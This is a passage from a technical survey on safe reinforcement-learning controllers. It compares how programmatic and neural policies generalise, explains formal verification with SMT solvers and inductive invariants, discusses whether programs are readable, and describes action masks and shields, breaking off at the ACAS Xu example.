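The Karel experiments suggest that what a controller observes also affects how well it generalises. Trivedi and colleagues trained programs and networks on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids. The programs often still worked, while the networks' performance usually fell sharply. But the comparison was uneven, because a Karel program can test only whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear and whether there is a marker on its own square, whereas one of the networks received the entire grid.

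Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same few readings as the programs, plus its own last action, because a robot halfway along a staircase gets the same readings whether it is going up or down. Each cell in the table gives the average score on small grids, then the score at 100×100. The maximum score is 1.

| Task | Programs | Network given the whole grid | Small network, few readings |
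|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The small network solved four of the five tasks perfectly at the large size, two more than the programs did. In a maze, a robot that senses only the squares next to it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in mazes of any size. A network that receives an entire 8×8 map can learn to depend on details of 8×8 maps.

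Restricting the inputs was not enough either. Trivedi and colleagues also tried a network with memory (an LSTM) on the restricted readings, and its maze score fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on the large grid. Rajabpour and colleagues think the simpler network was easier to train. They also searched many training settings to find a good one but took the other networks' scores from the earlier work, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

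The programs also failed to transfer on some tasks, even though they were legal programs in a small language with few inputs. In TopOff, where the robot adds markers to existing ones, their average score fell by three quarters on the large grid. In Harvester, where the robot collects markers from all over the grid, the average fell to zero.

### Parking and the sparse maze

The parking task, in which a car has to get out of a tight space, gave mixed results. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks with gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 units, then tested each on 100 starting positions with tighter gaps of 11.0 to 12.0.

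| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starts solved, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Starts solved, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Controllers that solved all 100, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Controllers that solved all 100, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks did much better in training and slightly better on average in the test, but their success rate dropped by 68 percentage points from training to test, compared with ten for the state machines. The last row matters most to a safety engineer, because it shows that two state machines never failed, whereas every network failed at least once. The other 28 state machines were unreliable, so using a state machine did not by itself make a controller dependable.

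Rajabpour and colleagues then designed a task, SparseMaze, to favour programs. Its corridors are two squares wide, so following a wall no longer works well, and the controller needs to remember where it has been. Networks with a memory, trained on 20×20 mazes, averaged 0.09 out of 1 at that size and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. The researchers also ran FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and improves the ones that score well. After 21 rounds it had written a breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores squares in order of their distance from the start and keeps a queue of those still to visit. The program scored 1.00 at both sizes.

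This is the clearest win for a program in the study, but it comes from a single run, and the inputs differed too. Rajabpour and colleagues pose the problem for an agent that senses only its surroundings, but the winning program reads the complete map of walls and the position of the goal, then plans the whole route before moving. But giving a network the map might not have closed the gap. In *COvolve* (2026), which uses a language model to write both controllers and test environments, standard reinforcement-learning networks scored near zero on the harder grid tasks even though they could observe everything.

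### Inputs, caution and program form

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of programs to their using fewer inputs. A network normally uses every input it gets, and it can learn accidental links between an input and the right action that disappear in a new setting. A designer can get the benefit of fewer inputs by disconnecting sensors, without writing a language. Anyone can check this safety measure before training.

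The hard part is choosing which inputs to remove. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained networks on small planning puzzles and tested them on larger ones. In six of ten types of puzzle, the networks solved all or nearly all of the larger cases. For example, they learned to stack blocks using four to seven blocks and then handled 17 without an error. In a delivery puzzle with trucks and planes, one version of the method solved only 36% of the test cases because the network could not work out whether a package was already in the right city. Adding that fact as an input raised the figure to 91%. Removing an input can therefore take away information the controller needs in a new situation, and the designer may not find out until that situation arises.

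The same puzzle also supports the explanation based on caution because, as with the racing cars, asking for a little less performance improved transfer. Ståhlberg and colleagues first trained the network to find the shortest route, but no compact rule gives the shortest route in every case. When they instead trained it to reach the destination without going round in circles, it solved all the test cases.

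A program may therefore transfer well because it drives slowly, not because of the language it is written in. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the racing programs would also have failed on new tracks if the search had found faster ones. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits PROPEL's results, where training made a slow hand-written controller faster and also made it crash. A better search algorithm could therefore find faster, less cautious programs in the same language. A designer who wants a slow car should build a speed limit into the language, because changing the reward only makes slow driving more likely, and some of the cautious networks still failed.

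A program's form can help it generalise, since a loop or a queue can express a method that works at any size, as the sparse maze shows. But FunSearch wrote its solution in Python, which allows almost any behaviour, so the maze result is evidence for using programs but little evidence about small languages. A tightly restricted language may have no queue, and adding one to improve transfer also allows many other programs.

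Python programs also did well in Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues' *Code to Control* (2026). A language model wrote controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways. Under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and narrower gaps, the best controllers from all three runs survived the full 20,000 steps without alteration. Some controllers that failed at first recovered after a search refitted their numerical constants, but none could cope with reversed gravity, which calls for a different program. The researchers didn't test a neural network under the same changes, so the experiment can't show that programs transfer better than neural networks. Other programs have failed to generalise, such as one for steel rolling that did badly on new targets.

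Refitting constants shows one way a restricted language helps when conditions change. Test results for the old controller don't apply to one with new constants, but a proof that covers the whole hypothesis space still does. The tank's operators can change c and a every season to suit the demand for water, and no setting will overflow the tank as long as b stays at zero.

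## Proving and reading programs in a small language

The proof about the tank takes a few sentences because each program only compares two numbers and picks a pumping rate. For more complicated controllers, engineers use software that searches for proofs, and whether it finds one depends partly on the language the controller is written in. A small language may also let people check a program by reading it, although a program that is easy to prove safe can be very hard to read.

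### Which questions a computer can settle

Suppose the designer allowed tank programs in Python. A program could then run an unrelated calculation and, once that finished, pump at full rate forever. If nobody draws water, this program overflows the tank if and only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always determine whether a program will overflow the tank could therefore determine whether any calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

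In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program in a general-purpose language. Engineers can still prove that a particular Python program is safe, but no tool will give the right answer for every program.

A small language can avoid the problem. The tank programs have no loops and use only linear arithmetic, which means adding variables, multiplying them by constants and comparing the results. If the surroundings are linear too, any question about a fixed number of steps can be answered by checking whether certain linear inequalities have a solution, which an algorithm can always do. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers perform this check. The user writes down the conditions under which an accident would happen.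 The solver either finds values that meet them, which describe an accident, or proves that there are none, so the accident cannot happen.

The number of steps has to be fixed, however, and a tank program may run once a minute for years. The program has no loop of its own, but it forms one with the tank. Wang and Zhu (2023) note in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* that verifying a controller together with its surroundings is undecidable in general. Proofs about unlimited running time therefore usually depend on finding an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and contains every state reachable in one step from any state in the set.

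### An invariant for the tank

With b = 0, the levels from 0 to 100 litres form an inductive invariant for the original tank. But if the pump carries out each command a minute late, the program "if level < 90 then add 10 else add 0" is no longer safe. Suppose the tank starts at 85 litres, the pump is idle for the first minute, and nobody draws water. The program reads 85 in each of the first two minutes and commands 10 litres both times. The first command raises the level to 95. The program then commands 0, but the pump is still carrying out the second command, which raises the level to 105.

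A proof for the slow pump has to keep track of the pending order as well as the level:

```
start:      level ≤ 100 and pending = 0
each step:  new level   = level + pending - drawn    (drawn ≥ 0)
            new pending = a if level < c, otherwise 0
unsafe:     level > 100
```

The set "level ≤ 100" is no longer an invariant, because a level of 100 with 10 litres pending leads to 110. A set that works is

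level + pending ≤ 100, where pending is either 0 or a

Every starting state is in this set, and no unsafe state is, because the pending order is never negative. If the level is at or above c, the new order is 0 and the new level is at most level + pending, which is at most 100. If the level is below c, the new level is below c + a and the new order is a, so their sum is below c + 2a. No step leaves the set as long as

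c + 2a ≤ 100

Of the 27 programs with b = 0, only the one with c = 90 and a = 10 breaks this condition, and it does overflow. An SMT solver can check the whole family in one query by treating a and c as unknowns. Checking an invariant is easy because it involves only one step at a time. The hard parts are finding the invariant and knowing that the pump is slow. The proof for the original tank is correct for a pump that responds at once, but a designer who relied on it here would have approved the program that overflows.

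### Proofs about decision trees

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER, the decision-tree method that lost little speed in the racing tests, to make such proofs practical. A tree of limited size can't copy its neural network everywhere, so VIPER gives each state s a weight:

V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

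V(s) is the network's estimate of the reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if it takes action a first. The weight is large where a wrong move would lose the game and close to zero where the choice hardly matters. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same imitation method without the weights needed 7,967.

For the proof, Bastani and colleagues built a simpler game in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play. A neural network got the maximum score in all 50 of its test games, and the 31-node tree that imitated it also played perfectly. They then used Z3, an SMT solver, to check whether the ball could start in the top half of the screen and fail to return there within 40 steps. The tree has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow 16^40 sequences of decisions, or about 10^48. The solver doesn't have to list them all, because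 each contradiction it finds rules out many at once.

Z3 found a start from which the tree loses. The ball begins near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth until it misses. Bastani and colleagues traced the problem to a region where the tree made an obviously poor move. After they either added one node to the tree or made the paddle one unit longer, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The network did not lose from that start, so the tree, which had played perfectly in testing, had introduced the error.

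They could not prove anything comparable for Atari Pong because they had no mathematical model of the game. Instead, they measured robustness, which is how far the readings can shift before the controller changes its action. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five game states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds to check a network on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. A robustness result shows that small errors in the readings won't change the action, but the action may still be wrong.

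Their proof for a pole balanced on a cart used a tree with a single test and took 1.5 seconds. It covers ten steps of a simplified, linear version of the physics, whereas the test runs lasted 200 steps. They also checked for stability, the tendency to settle at the upright position, and neither the tree nor its network was stable. Both still scored perfectly because the reward required only that the pole stay up. They got a stable tree by imitating a standard controller from control engineering instead of the network.

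### Searching for the program and the proof together

When a proof about a VIPER tree fails, a person has to repair the tree. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) automates this step. The user supplies a sketch of the program, usually a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and a sketch of the invariant, which is the set of states where a polynomial E is zero or negative. The method searches for coefficients such that E is positive in every unsafe state, is at most zero in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. E then stays at or below zero throughout a run, so the run never reaches an unsafe state.

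One of their examples is an oscillator with position x and velocity y. It starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The search found the program 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant for it, but the invariant did not include the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The method then searched again around that state and found 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant covers the remaining starting states. The final program checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching formula. Each formula keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the combined program is safe from every starting state.

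If a proof attempt fails, the method halves the region of starting states and tries again. This process may never finish, and a failed attempt doesn't mean the program is unsafe. In practice, Zhu and colleagues obtained a program and a proof for each of their 15 tasks, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes per task. The neural networks they had trained broke the safety rule in simulation on eight of those tasks.

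The proved programs performed worse than the networks. In a self-driving task, the program took 3.5 times as many steps to settle as the network. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the network control the system and kept the program as a shield, which takes over when the network's next action would take the system outside the invariant.

The sketch of the invariant is another hand-written restriction, and a poor choice can prevent a proof. For the pendulum, the method found no invariant within two hours when E could contain only squares and simpler terms. When fourth powers were allowed, it found one in 23 seconds. But for a platoon of eight cars, with 16 variables, allowing eighth powers made the problem too large to finish. If the method finds no proof, the program may be unsafe, or the language for the invariant may be too small or too large.

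The proofs also depend on how the researchers modeled the physics. Zhu and colleagues used Euler's method to approximate continuous motion in steps of 0.01 seconds, and they acknowledge that this approximation can be poor when the forces are highly non-linear.

### Proof during training

All of these methods train an unrestricted network first, which may cause accidents while it learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed this with a method called REVEL:

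1. Start from a hand-written safe program g and an invariant φ that proves it safe.
2. Train a neural network f to imitate g.
3. Improve f by reinforcement learning. The network's action goes ahead only if every state that could follow lies in φ. Otherwise g chooses the action.
4. Find a new program that imitates the combined controller and has its own proof. Return to step 2.

Only the programs need proofs, because the network can act only when the result is certain to stay inside φ. Each program divides the possible states into regions and uses a linear formula in each one. Before adjusting a formula, REVEL proves that every choice of coefficients in a box around the current values is safe, then keeps the new values inside the box. Replacing the program as the network improves gives the network more freedom to act. On four of ten tasks, REVEL did better than a version that kept the original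 program throughout.

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with two other training methods, one ordinary and one designed for safety. Each broke the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks, in one case almost 10,000 times per training run. REVEL's proof rules out such violations for a fixed number of steps. REVEL performed about as well as the ordinary method, or better, on seven tasks. It needed more computing time, since the search for safe programs took an average of 87% of that time on eight of the ten tasks.

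REVEL also needs a worst-case model of the surroundings, which Anderson and colleagues built by hand for each task. Where the physics involved a curve, they enclosed it between straight-line upper and lower bounds. A proof that holds for everything between the bounds also holds for the curve, so this is safer than an approximation that may err in either direction. But they warn that users who describe the surroundings or the safety rule badly may trust a system that isn't safe.

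Wang and Zhu's method, VEL, uses failed proofs to improve the controller. It first trains a program made of "if" tests and linear formulas. A tool called Flow* then calculates a region containing every state the system could be in at each moment, including between control steps. Flow* overestimates this region, and the errors build up. In one case, a program reached its target in extensive simulations, but the calculated region kept growing until it no longer fitted inside the target.

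VEL measures how far the region extends beyond the target or into forbidden areas, and uses this distance as a loss. It changes the program's constants slightly in random directions, repeats the calculation, and moves towards the constants that give a smaller loss. The program has a proof when the loss reaches zero, which happened on all 14 test tasks. The calculation uses the smooth blend of the two branches of each "if", as in Qiu and Zhu's training method, so the proof applies to the blended controller. The same program with ordinary "if" statements would need a new proof.

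### A true theorem with little content

A correct proof can be of little use. Verma and colleagues proved that their racing program's steering command always has a magnitude below 101.08 and its acceleration command lies between −54.53 and 53.03, assuming that the engine-speed reading lies between 0 and 1 and the car's position on the track between −1 and 1. They call these bounds "not very useful" in the simulator because it limits every command to a preset range anyway.

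The acceleration bound is so wide mainly because the proof allows the engine speed to jump across its whole range between two readings, and the program multiplies that change by 48.79. Verma and colleagues got a tighter bound by assuming that the readings change slowly. If the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. The corresponding limit for a steering program was 0.11.

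This second result describes smooth driving, but neither theorem shows that the car stays on the track. The proofs relate only readings to commands, because they contain no model of the car or the road. A program that steers smoothly into a wall could satisfy both theorems. The small language made the proofs easy, but proving that the car won't crash would also have required a model of the track.

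### How much the language contributes

Neural network controllers can also be verified if their environment is simple enough. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* has language models write the weights of small networks, then uses the model checker Storm to calculate the exact probability that a network meets its requirement. The controller's form doesn't matter, because Storm needs only the controller's action in each reachable state.

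In all 18 runs on three tasks, the written network achieved the highest probability of success that any controller could. On a slippery grid, where the controller can't avoid every hole, this probability was 0.822. For a taxi completing two jobs and a trader reaching a target sum, the probability was 1. The networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons, and the largest model had 16,496 states.

The same experiments show why an exact check is useful. One taxi network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but satisfied a fuel-safety rule with probability 0. Another chose optimally in only 39% of states but completed its jobs every time, because it never reached the states where it chose badly. But the proofs covered only the stated task. Two of six networks that were certain to complete two jobs had no chance of completing a third.

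When positions and speeds vary continuously, it is impossible to check every state individually, so the form of the controller matters more. Bastani and colleagues used the formulas in their decision tree for a balancing task to prove it stable in 3.9 seconds. Checking the state space piece by piece, which they believed was the only option for a neural network at the time, covered about 10^-15 of the volume in over ten minutes.

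Later tools narrowed the gap. Wang and Zhu ran two of them, ReachNN* and Verisig, on neural controllers for VEL's 14 tasks. These are some of the times, with the program's time covering only its final proof:

| Task | Program | Network, ReachNN* | Network, Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 s | 57 s | no proof |
| Cart on a spring (Tora) | 4 s | no proof | 83 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 s | no proof | 1,512 s |
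| CartPole | 9 s | no proof | no proof |
| MountainCar | 233 s | not applicable | 52 s |

At least one tool verified the untuned network on ten of the 14 tasks, while only seven of the programs had a proof before VEL began adjusting them. The comparison is rough, because the networks were tested with two tools and the programs with one, and Wang and Zhu did not intend it as a contest. Still, it suggests that the main benefit of the small language was speed. Most of the program proofs took less than ten seconds, which made it practical to repeat the calculation after every adjustment until the other seven programs also had proofs.

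Having a model of the environment appears to matter more for verification than the language does. Given a complete model of a small world, Storm could verify networks that have no readable structure. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong and could not prove that their tree plays it correctly, even though each of the tree's decisions is a simple comparison. The language becomes important when a model exists but has too many states to list.

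### Can people read these programs?

Verma and colleagues describe their programs as "human-readable by construction" and say that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) later introduced a score for interpretability called LINT. One language model describes a program's behaviour in ordinary words, without explaining how to write the program. Another tries to rebuild the program from the description. The score is high if the rebuilt program behaves like the original.

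In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis tested the score by adding useless code to make programs harder to read without changing their behaviour. In MicroRTS, a strategy game, the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 72% of the time with no added code, 65% with a few useless lines and 58% with longer additions. For Karel, the grid robot, the corresponding figures were 33%, 18% and 9%.

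They also asked 93 people with some programming experience to rate programs and to pick the video that matched each program's behaviour. The 33 people in the Karel study gave these results:

| Karel program | Average rating, 1 to 5 | Chose the right video | LINT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 4.25 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 69% | 0.63 |
| TopOff | 3.09 | 31% | 0.05 |
| FourCorners | 2.94 | 56% | 0.01 |
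| Seeder | 2.53 | 66% | 0.02 |

All five programs use the same small language, so the language alone doesn't make a program readable. The ratings were an unreliable guide to understanding. People rated TopOff slightly easier than FourCorners and Seeder but were much worse at recognising what it did. Some participants said they could rule out wrong videos for Seeder, which may have raised its result. In the MicroRTS study, the two original programs each received an average rating of 3.9, yet participants picked the right video only 56% and 59% of the time. Many of those participants were near-beginners, and engineers who use a language every day would probably do better.

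LINT is a rough substitute for such studies. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. It separated the easy Karel programs from the hard ones but could not rank the hard ones. Asking a language model to rate the programs directly did not work, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.16.

The study did not include programs like the racing controllers, which combine several weighted readings in each test and action. Bashir and colleagues expect general programmers to find most of them unreadable, though an expert might follow a short one. They also point out that trees of this kind are mathematically equivalent to a common type of neural network, so if every such tree counted as readable, those networks would too.

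The programs with the best proofs are often among the hardest to read. One of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum programs has three branches, and the test for each is a fourth-degree polynomial with more than a dozen terms and coefficients as large as 115,496. An SMT solver or similar tool can handle these tests, but an engineer could not tell from the text which branch applies when the pendulum leans ten degrees. Large decision trees have a similar problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a VIPER tree always provides a list of rules that leads to its action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

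Reading a program is more practical when a proof tool has already found the place to look. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree after examining one losing game and the part of the tree responsible for it. They didn't have to understand the other branches, because Z3 then rechecked the whole tree.

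## Limiting the actions a controller may take

When a controller is too large to read or verify, a designer can restrict its actions instead of how it is written. The controller can then be any program or neural network, because the restriction applies only to its output. A fixed action vocabulary gives the controller the same list of actions in every state. An action mask removes some of these actions in each state before the controller chooses, and a shield checks the choice afterwards and changes it if it is unsafe.

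### Vocabulary, mask and shield

The designer writes the list of allowed actions, or action vocabulary, once before training and doesn't need to change the learning algorithm. The tank's pump has the same three settings at every water level, as a language-model agent may have a fixed list of tools. The list can exclude a command such as 50 litres a minute entirely, but it can't exclude a command only at the water levels where it is dangerous. Adding 10 litres is harmless when the tank holds 40 litres but makes it overflow when it holds 95. To prevent overflow with the list alone, the designer would have to remove every setting except 0.

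A mask uses a safety function, safe(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. Before each choice, the mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

π_masked(a | s) = safe(s, a)·π(a | s) / Σ safe(s, b)·π(b | s), summed over all actions b

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the controller gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to adding 0, 5 and 10 litres. The mask removes the 10-litre option, and the other two probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6. Training then adjusts these masked probabilities.

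Q-learning, which estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of each action, needs a change to its update. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it corrects its estimate by a fraction of

r + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a), with the maximum taken over the permitted actions b in s′

If the maximum covered all actions, the algorithm might base its value for a tank holding 95 litres on the reward for adding 10 more, which the mask will never allow.

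A shield carries out the controller's proposed action if it is safe. Otherwise, the shield can replace it with a random safe action, the nearest safe action (called projection), or the output of a trusted failsafe controller, as when Zhu and colleagues had a program they had proved safe take over from a network. If the pump accepted any rate from 0 to 10 and the controller proposed 8 at a level of 95 litres, projection would give 5, random replacement would give a rate between 0 and 5, and a cautious failsafe would give 0.

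The proposed action and the executed action may now differ, so the designer has to decide which one the algorithm learns from. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four options:

- record the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned
- do the same, but subtract a penalty whenever the shield steps in
- record the executed action
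- record both the penalised proposal and the executed action

The choice matters most for algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which assume that the current policy produced their training data. An action that the shield substituted breaks this assumption. The type of shield also affects exploration. A shield that uses projection moves many different unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range, so the controller tries actions there far more often than actions in the middle.

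### A safe action must always remain

Removing unsafe actions guarantees safety only if the controller never runs out of safe ones. The designer needs a set S of permitted states that contains no accidents and meets this condition:

for every state s in S, there is an action a such that every state that could follow is also in S

S is an inductive invariant like those in the tank proofs, except that the controller can still choose among actions while the system is in S. The mask permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in S, so a system that starts there always has a permitted action.

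A car approaches a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller either keeps the speed constant or brakes. If the mask removes an action only when it would cause a crash within the next 0.1 seconds, it still permits keeping speed with 9, 5 or 2 metres left, because the car travels only one metre in that time. But once the gap is below 10 metres, no later choice can prevent a crash. A car that starts braking one metre from the wall hits it at about 9.5 m/s.

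A correct mask keeps the car in the states where

gap ≥ v²/10

At 10 m/s, the mask permits keeping speed only if at least 11 metres remain, because the car will travel one metre during the step and then need ten to stop. The mask always permits braking. Each step of braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a car with just enough room to stop before the step still has just enough after it. Like the faulty mask, this one looks only 0.1 seconds ahead, but it checks whether the car will still be able to stop, not just whether it will have crashed.

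Another method is to simulate the proposed action followed by a complete emergency manoeuvre. Krasowski and colleagues note that the simulation must run until the system reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill, or until the task ends. For this car, the simulation must cover about two seconds.

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) classify states by how many of the available actions are acceptable. In a "safe" state every action is acceptable, and in a "critical" state only some are. In a "dangerous" state no accident has happened yet, but every action exceeds the risk limit. In one of their examples, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, where even braking ends in a collision. If a controller reaches a dangerous state, their method permits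 only the least risky action.

With a risk limit of zero, a controller that starts in a safe or critical state never reaches a dangerous one. A limit above zero applies to each action and does not cap the total risk. In a test on a grid of slippery ice with holes, Rieder and colleagues permitted any action with a risk of at most 7.5%. They calculated this risk by assuming that the controller would take the safest available action at every later step, but the learned controller can take another risk instead. Ten independent 7.5% risks give a 54% chance of at least one accident. In Junges and colleagues' example, two individually acceptable choices likewise combined into an unsafe policy.

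### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same set of safe states for all the methods and repeated each training run ten times. None of the protected controllers broke the safety rule during or after training.

The table gives the average reward of quadrotor controllers trained with three learning algorithms. Higher rewards (closer to zero) are better. The shields recorded the proposed action without a penalty. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is another standard algorithm.

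| Algorithm | No protection | Mask | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

A different protected method does best in each row. Replacement did best on average over all five algorithm versions, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it partly because it is simple to build. They advise against projection unless a suitable optimisation method already exists, because small numerical errors sometimes left their optimiser without a solution. Projection also tends to leave the system near the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step.

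The unprotected controllers in the first and third rows had violation rates of 94% and 95%. The unprotected controller in the second row had no violations after training and earned the highest reward in its row. Protection can therefore reduce performance when a controller would have learned to be safe without it, but a designer can't know before training whether it will.

How the algorithm learned from the shield's corrections mattered as much as the type of shield. With continuous PPO and random replacement, recording the executed action produced a controller that needed correction in 86% of steps and scored −0.43. Using a penalty instead reduced corrections to 10% of steps and raised the score to −0.28. Both controllers were safe behind the shield, but the first one's accident-free record is no evidence of how it would behave without the shield.

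### Masks for continuous actions

A mask can check three pump settings one by one, but not every possible steering angle. The continuous mask in Krasowski and colleagues' comparison worked only if the safe actions formed a box with the same centre as the full action space. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended continuous masking to any convex set of safe actions, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

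Their "ray mask" shrinks the action space towards the centre c of the permitted set:

new action = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)·(a − c)

Here λ_safe is the distance from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the permitted set, and λ_all is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the full action space. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.2 to 0.6 is safe, so c = 0.2. An output of 1 becomes 0.6, and an output of −1 becomes −0.2. An output of 0.6 becomes 0.4, even though it was already safe. Every output now gives a safe command, and the policy-gradient formula can use the controller's original probabilities.

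In Stolz and colleagues' "generator mask", the controller chooses coordinates, which a linear formula converts into permitted actions. They compared both masks with unrestricted PPO and random replacement on four tasks. In three, the permitted actions were those that avoided a collision or kept a quadrotor in a safe set. The fourth set a fixed limit on a walking robot's total power.

| Task | Actions left | Unrestricted | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
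|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Quadrotor, two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor, three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1.2 | 234.9 | 1,941.8 | 1,443.6 |

Restricting the actions raised the reward on every task, and unrestricted PPO never learned a useful policy for the three-dimensional quadrotor or the walking robot. Masks had no clear advantage over replacement on the quadrotors, so most of the gain there came from never carrying out a forbidden action. The gain on the walking robot looks larger than it is because each episode ended as soon as the robot exceeded its power limit. Over 92% of the possible actions exceeded it, which left unrestricted PPO with almost nothing to learn from. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, unrestricted PPO did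 slightly better than the ray mask, but it almost always used forbidden actions.

The masks also slowed training. On the walking robot, training with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as training with unrestricted PPO, and training with the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. A third version, which set the probability outside the permitted set to zero as a discrete mask does, took about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that test.

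Obstacles often make the set of permitted actions non-convex. For example, a drone that can pass a building on either side has two separate ranges of safe headings. Grams (2023), in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning*, tested several methods on this problem. When the obstacles appeared only after training, the only effective method was to divide the headings into a discrete list and mask the unsafe ones.

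### Learned masks and explained masks

Writing safe(s, a) by hand is difficult when the controller sees only an image. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) trained a neural network to supply part of the mask. The designer supplies logical rules, for example that a Sudoku player may write a 1 in a square only if its row and column contain no 1. The network learns to estimate which numbers are on the board, using only labels that tell it whether each move broke a rule. The mask then applies the designer's rules to the network's most likely estimate of the board.

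On a 5×5 Sudoku with handwritten digits, 2.5% of episodes still contained a violation, compared with 100% for ordinary PPO. Across 16 puzzles the rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, and it was higher early in training, when the network often misread the board. The method makes violations much rarer but does not guarantee that they never occur, because the logic applies the rules to the board as the network reads it. If the network misreads a digit, the logic can allow a move that breaks the rules on the actual board.

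The rules have the same weakness as the short-sighted braking mask. In another of the puzzles, the player places four queens on a 4×4 board so that none attacks another. The rule permits any square that no queen already on the board attacks, so the first queen can go in a corner. But no solution has a queen in a corner, so a player that starts there will run out of permitted moves before placing all four, even if it reads the board perfectly.

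Rieder and colleagues worked on masks that are correct for their model but too large to inspect. For a car that can change speed on a three-lane road, the table of permitted actions has 232,216 entries. They replaced it with a 57-node decision tree that classifies the state by risk. Smaller trees, averaging about 45 nodes, show which actions are acceptable. One rule in the two-lane version forbids changing lanes when there is a car alongside. The trees reproduce the risk classes exactly. When an action is forbidden, the method can show a sequence of events leading from it to an accident.

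An engineer could use such trees to spot a missing or mistaken rule before training. But Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and have not yet tested whether people understand them. Bashir and colleagues' Karel study is a reason to be cautious about assuming they do.

### Five advisories for avoiding a collision

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories each second: turn left at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, turn right at either rate, or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The original design looked up its advisories in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the tables into 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time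 until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

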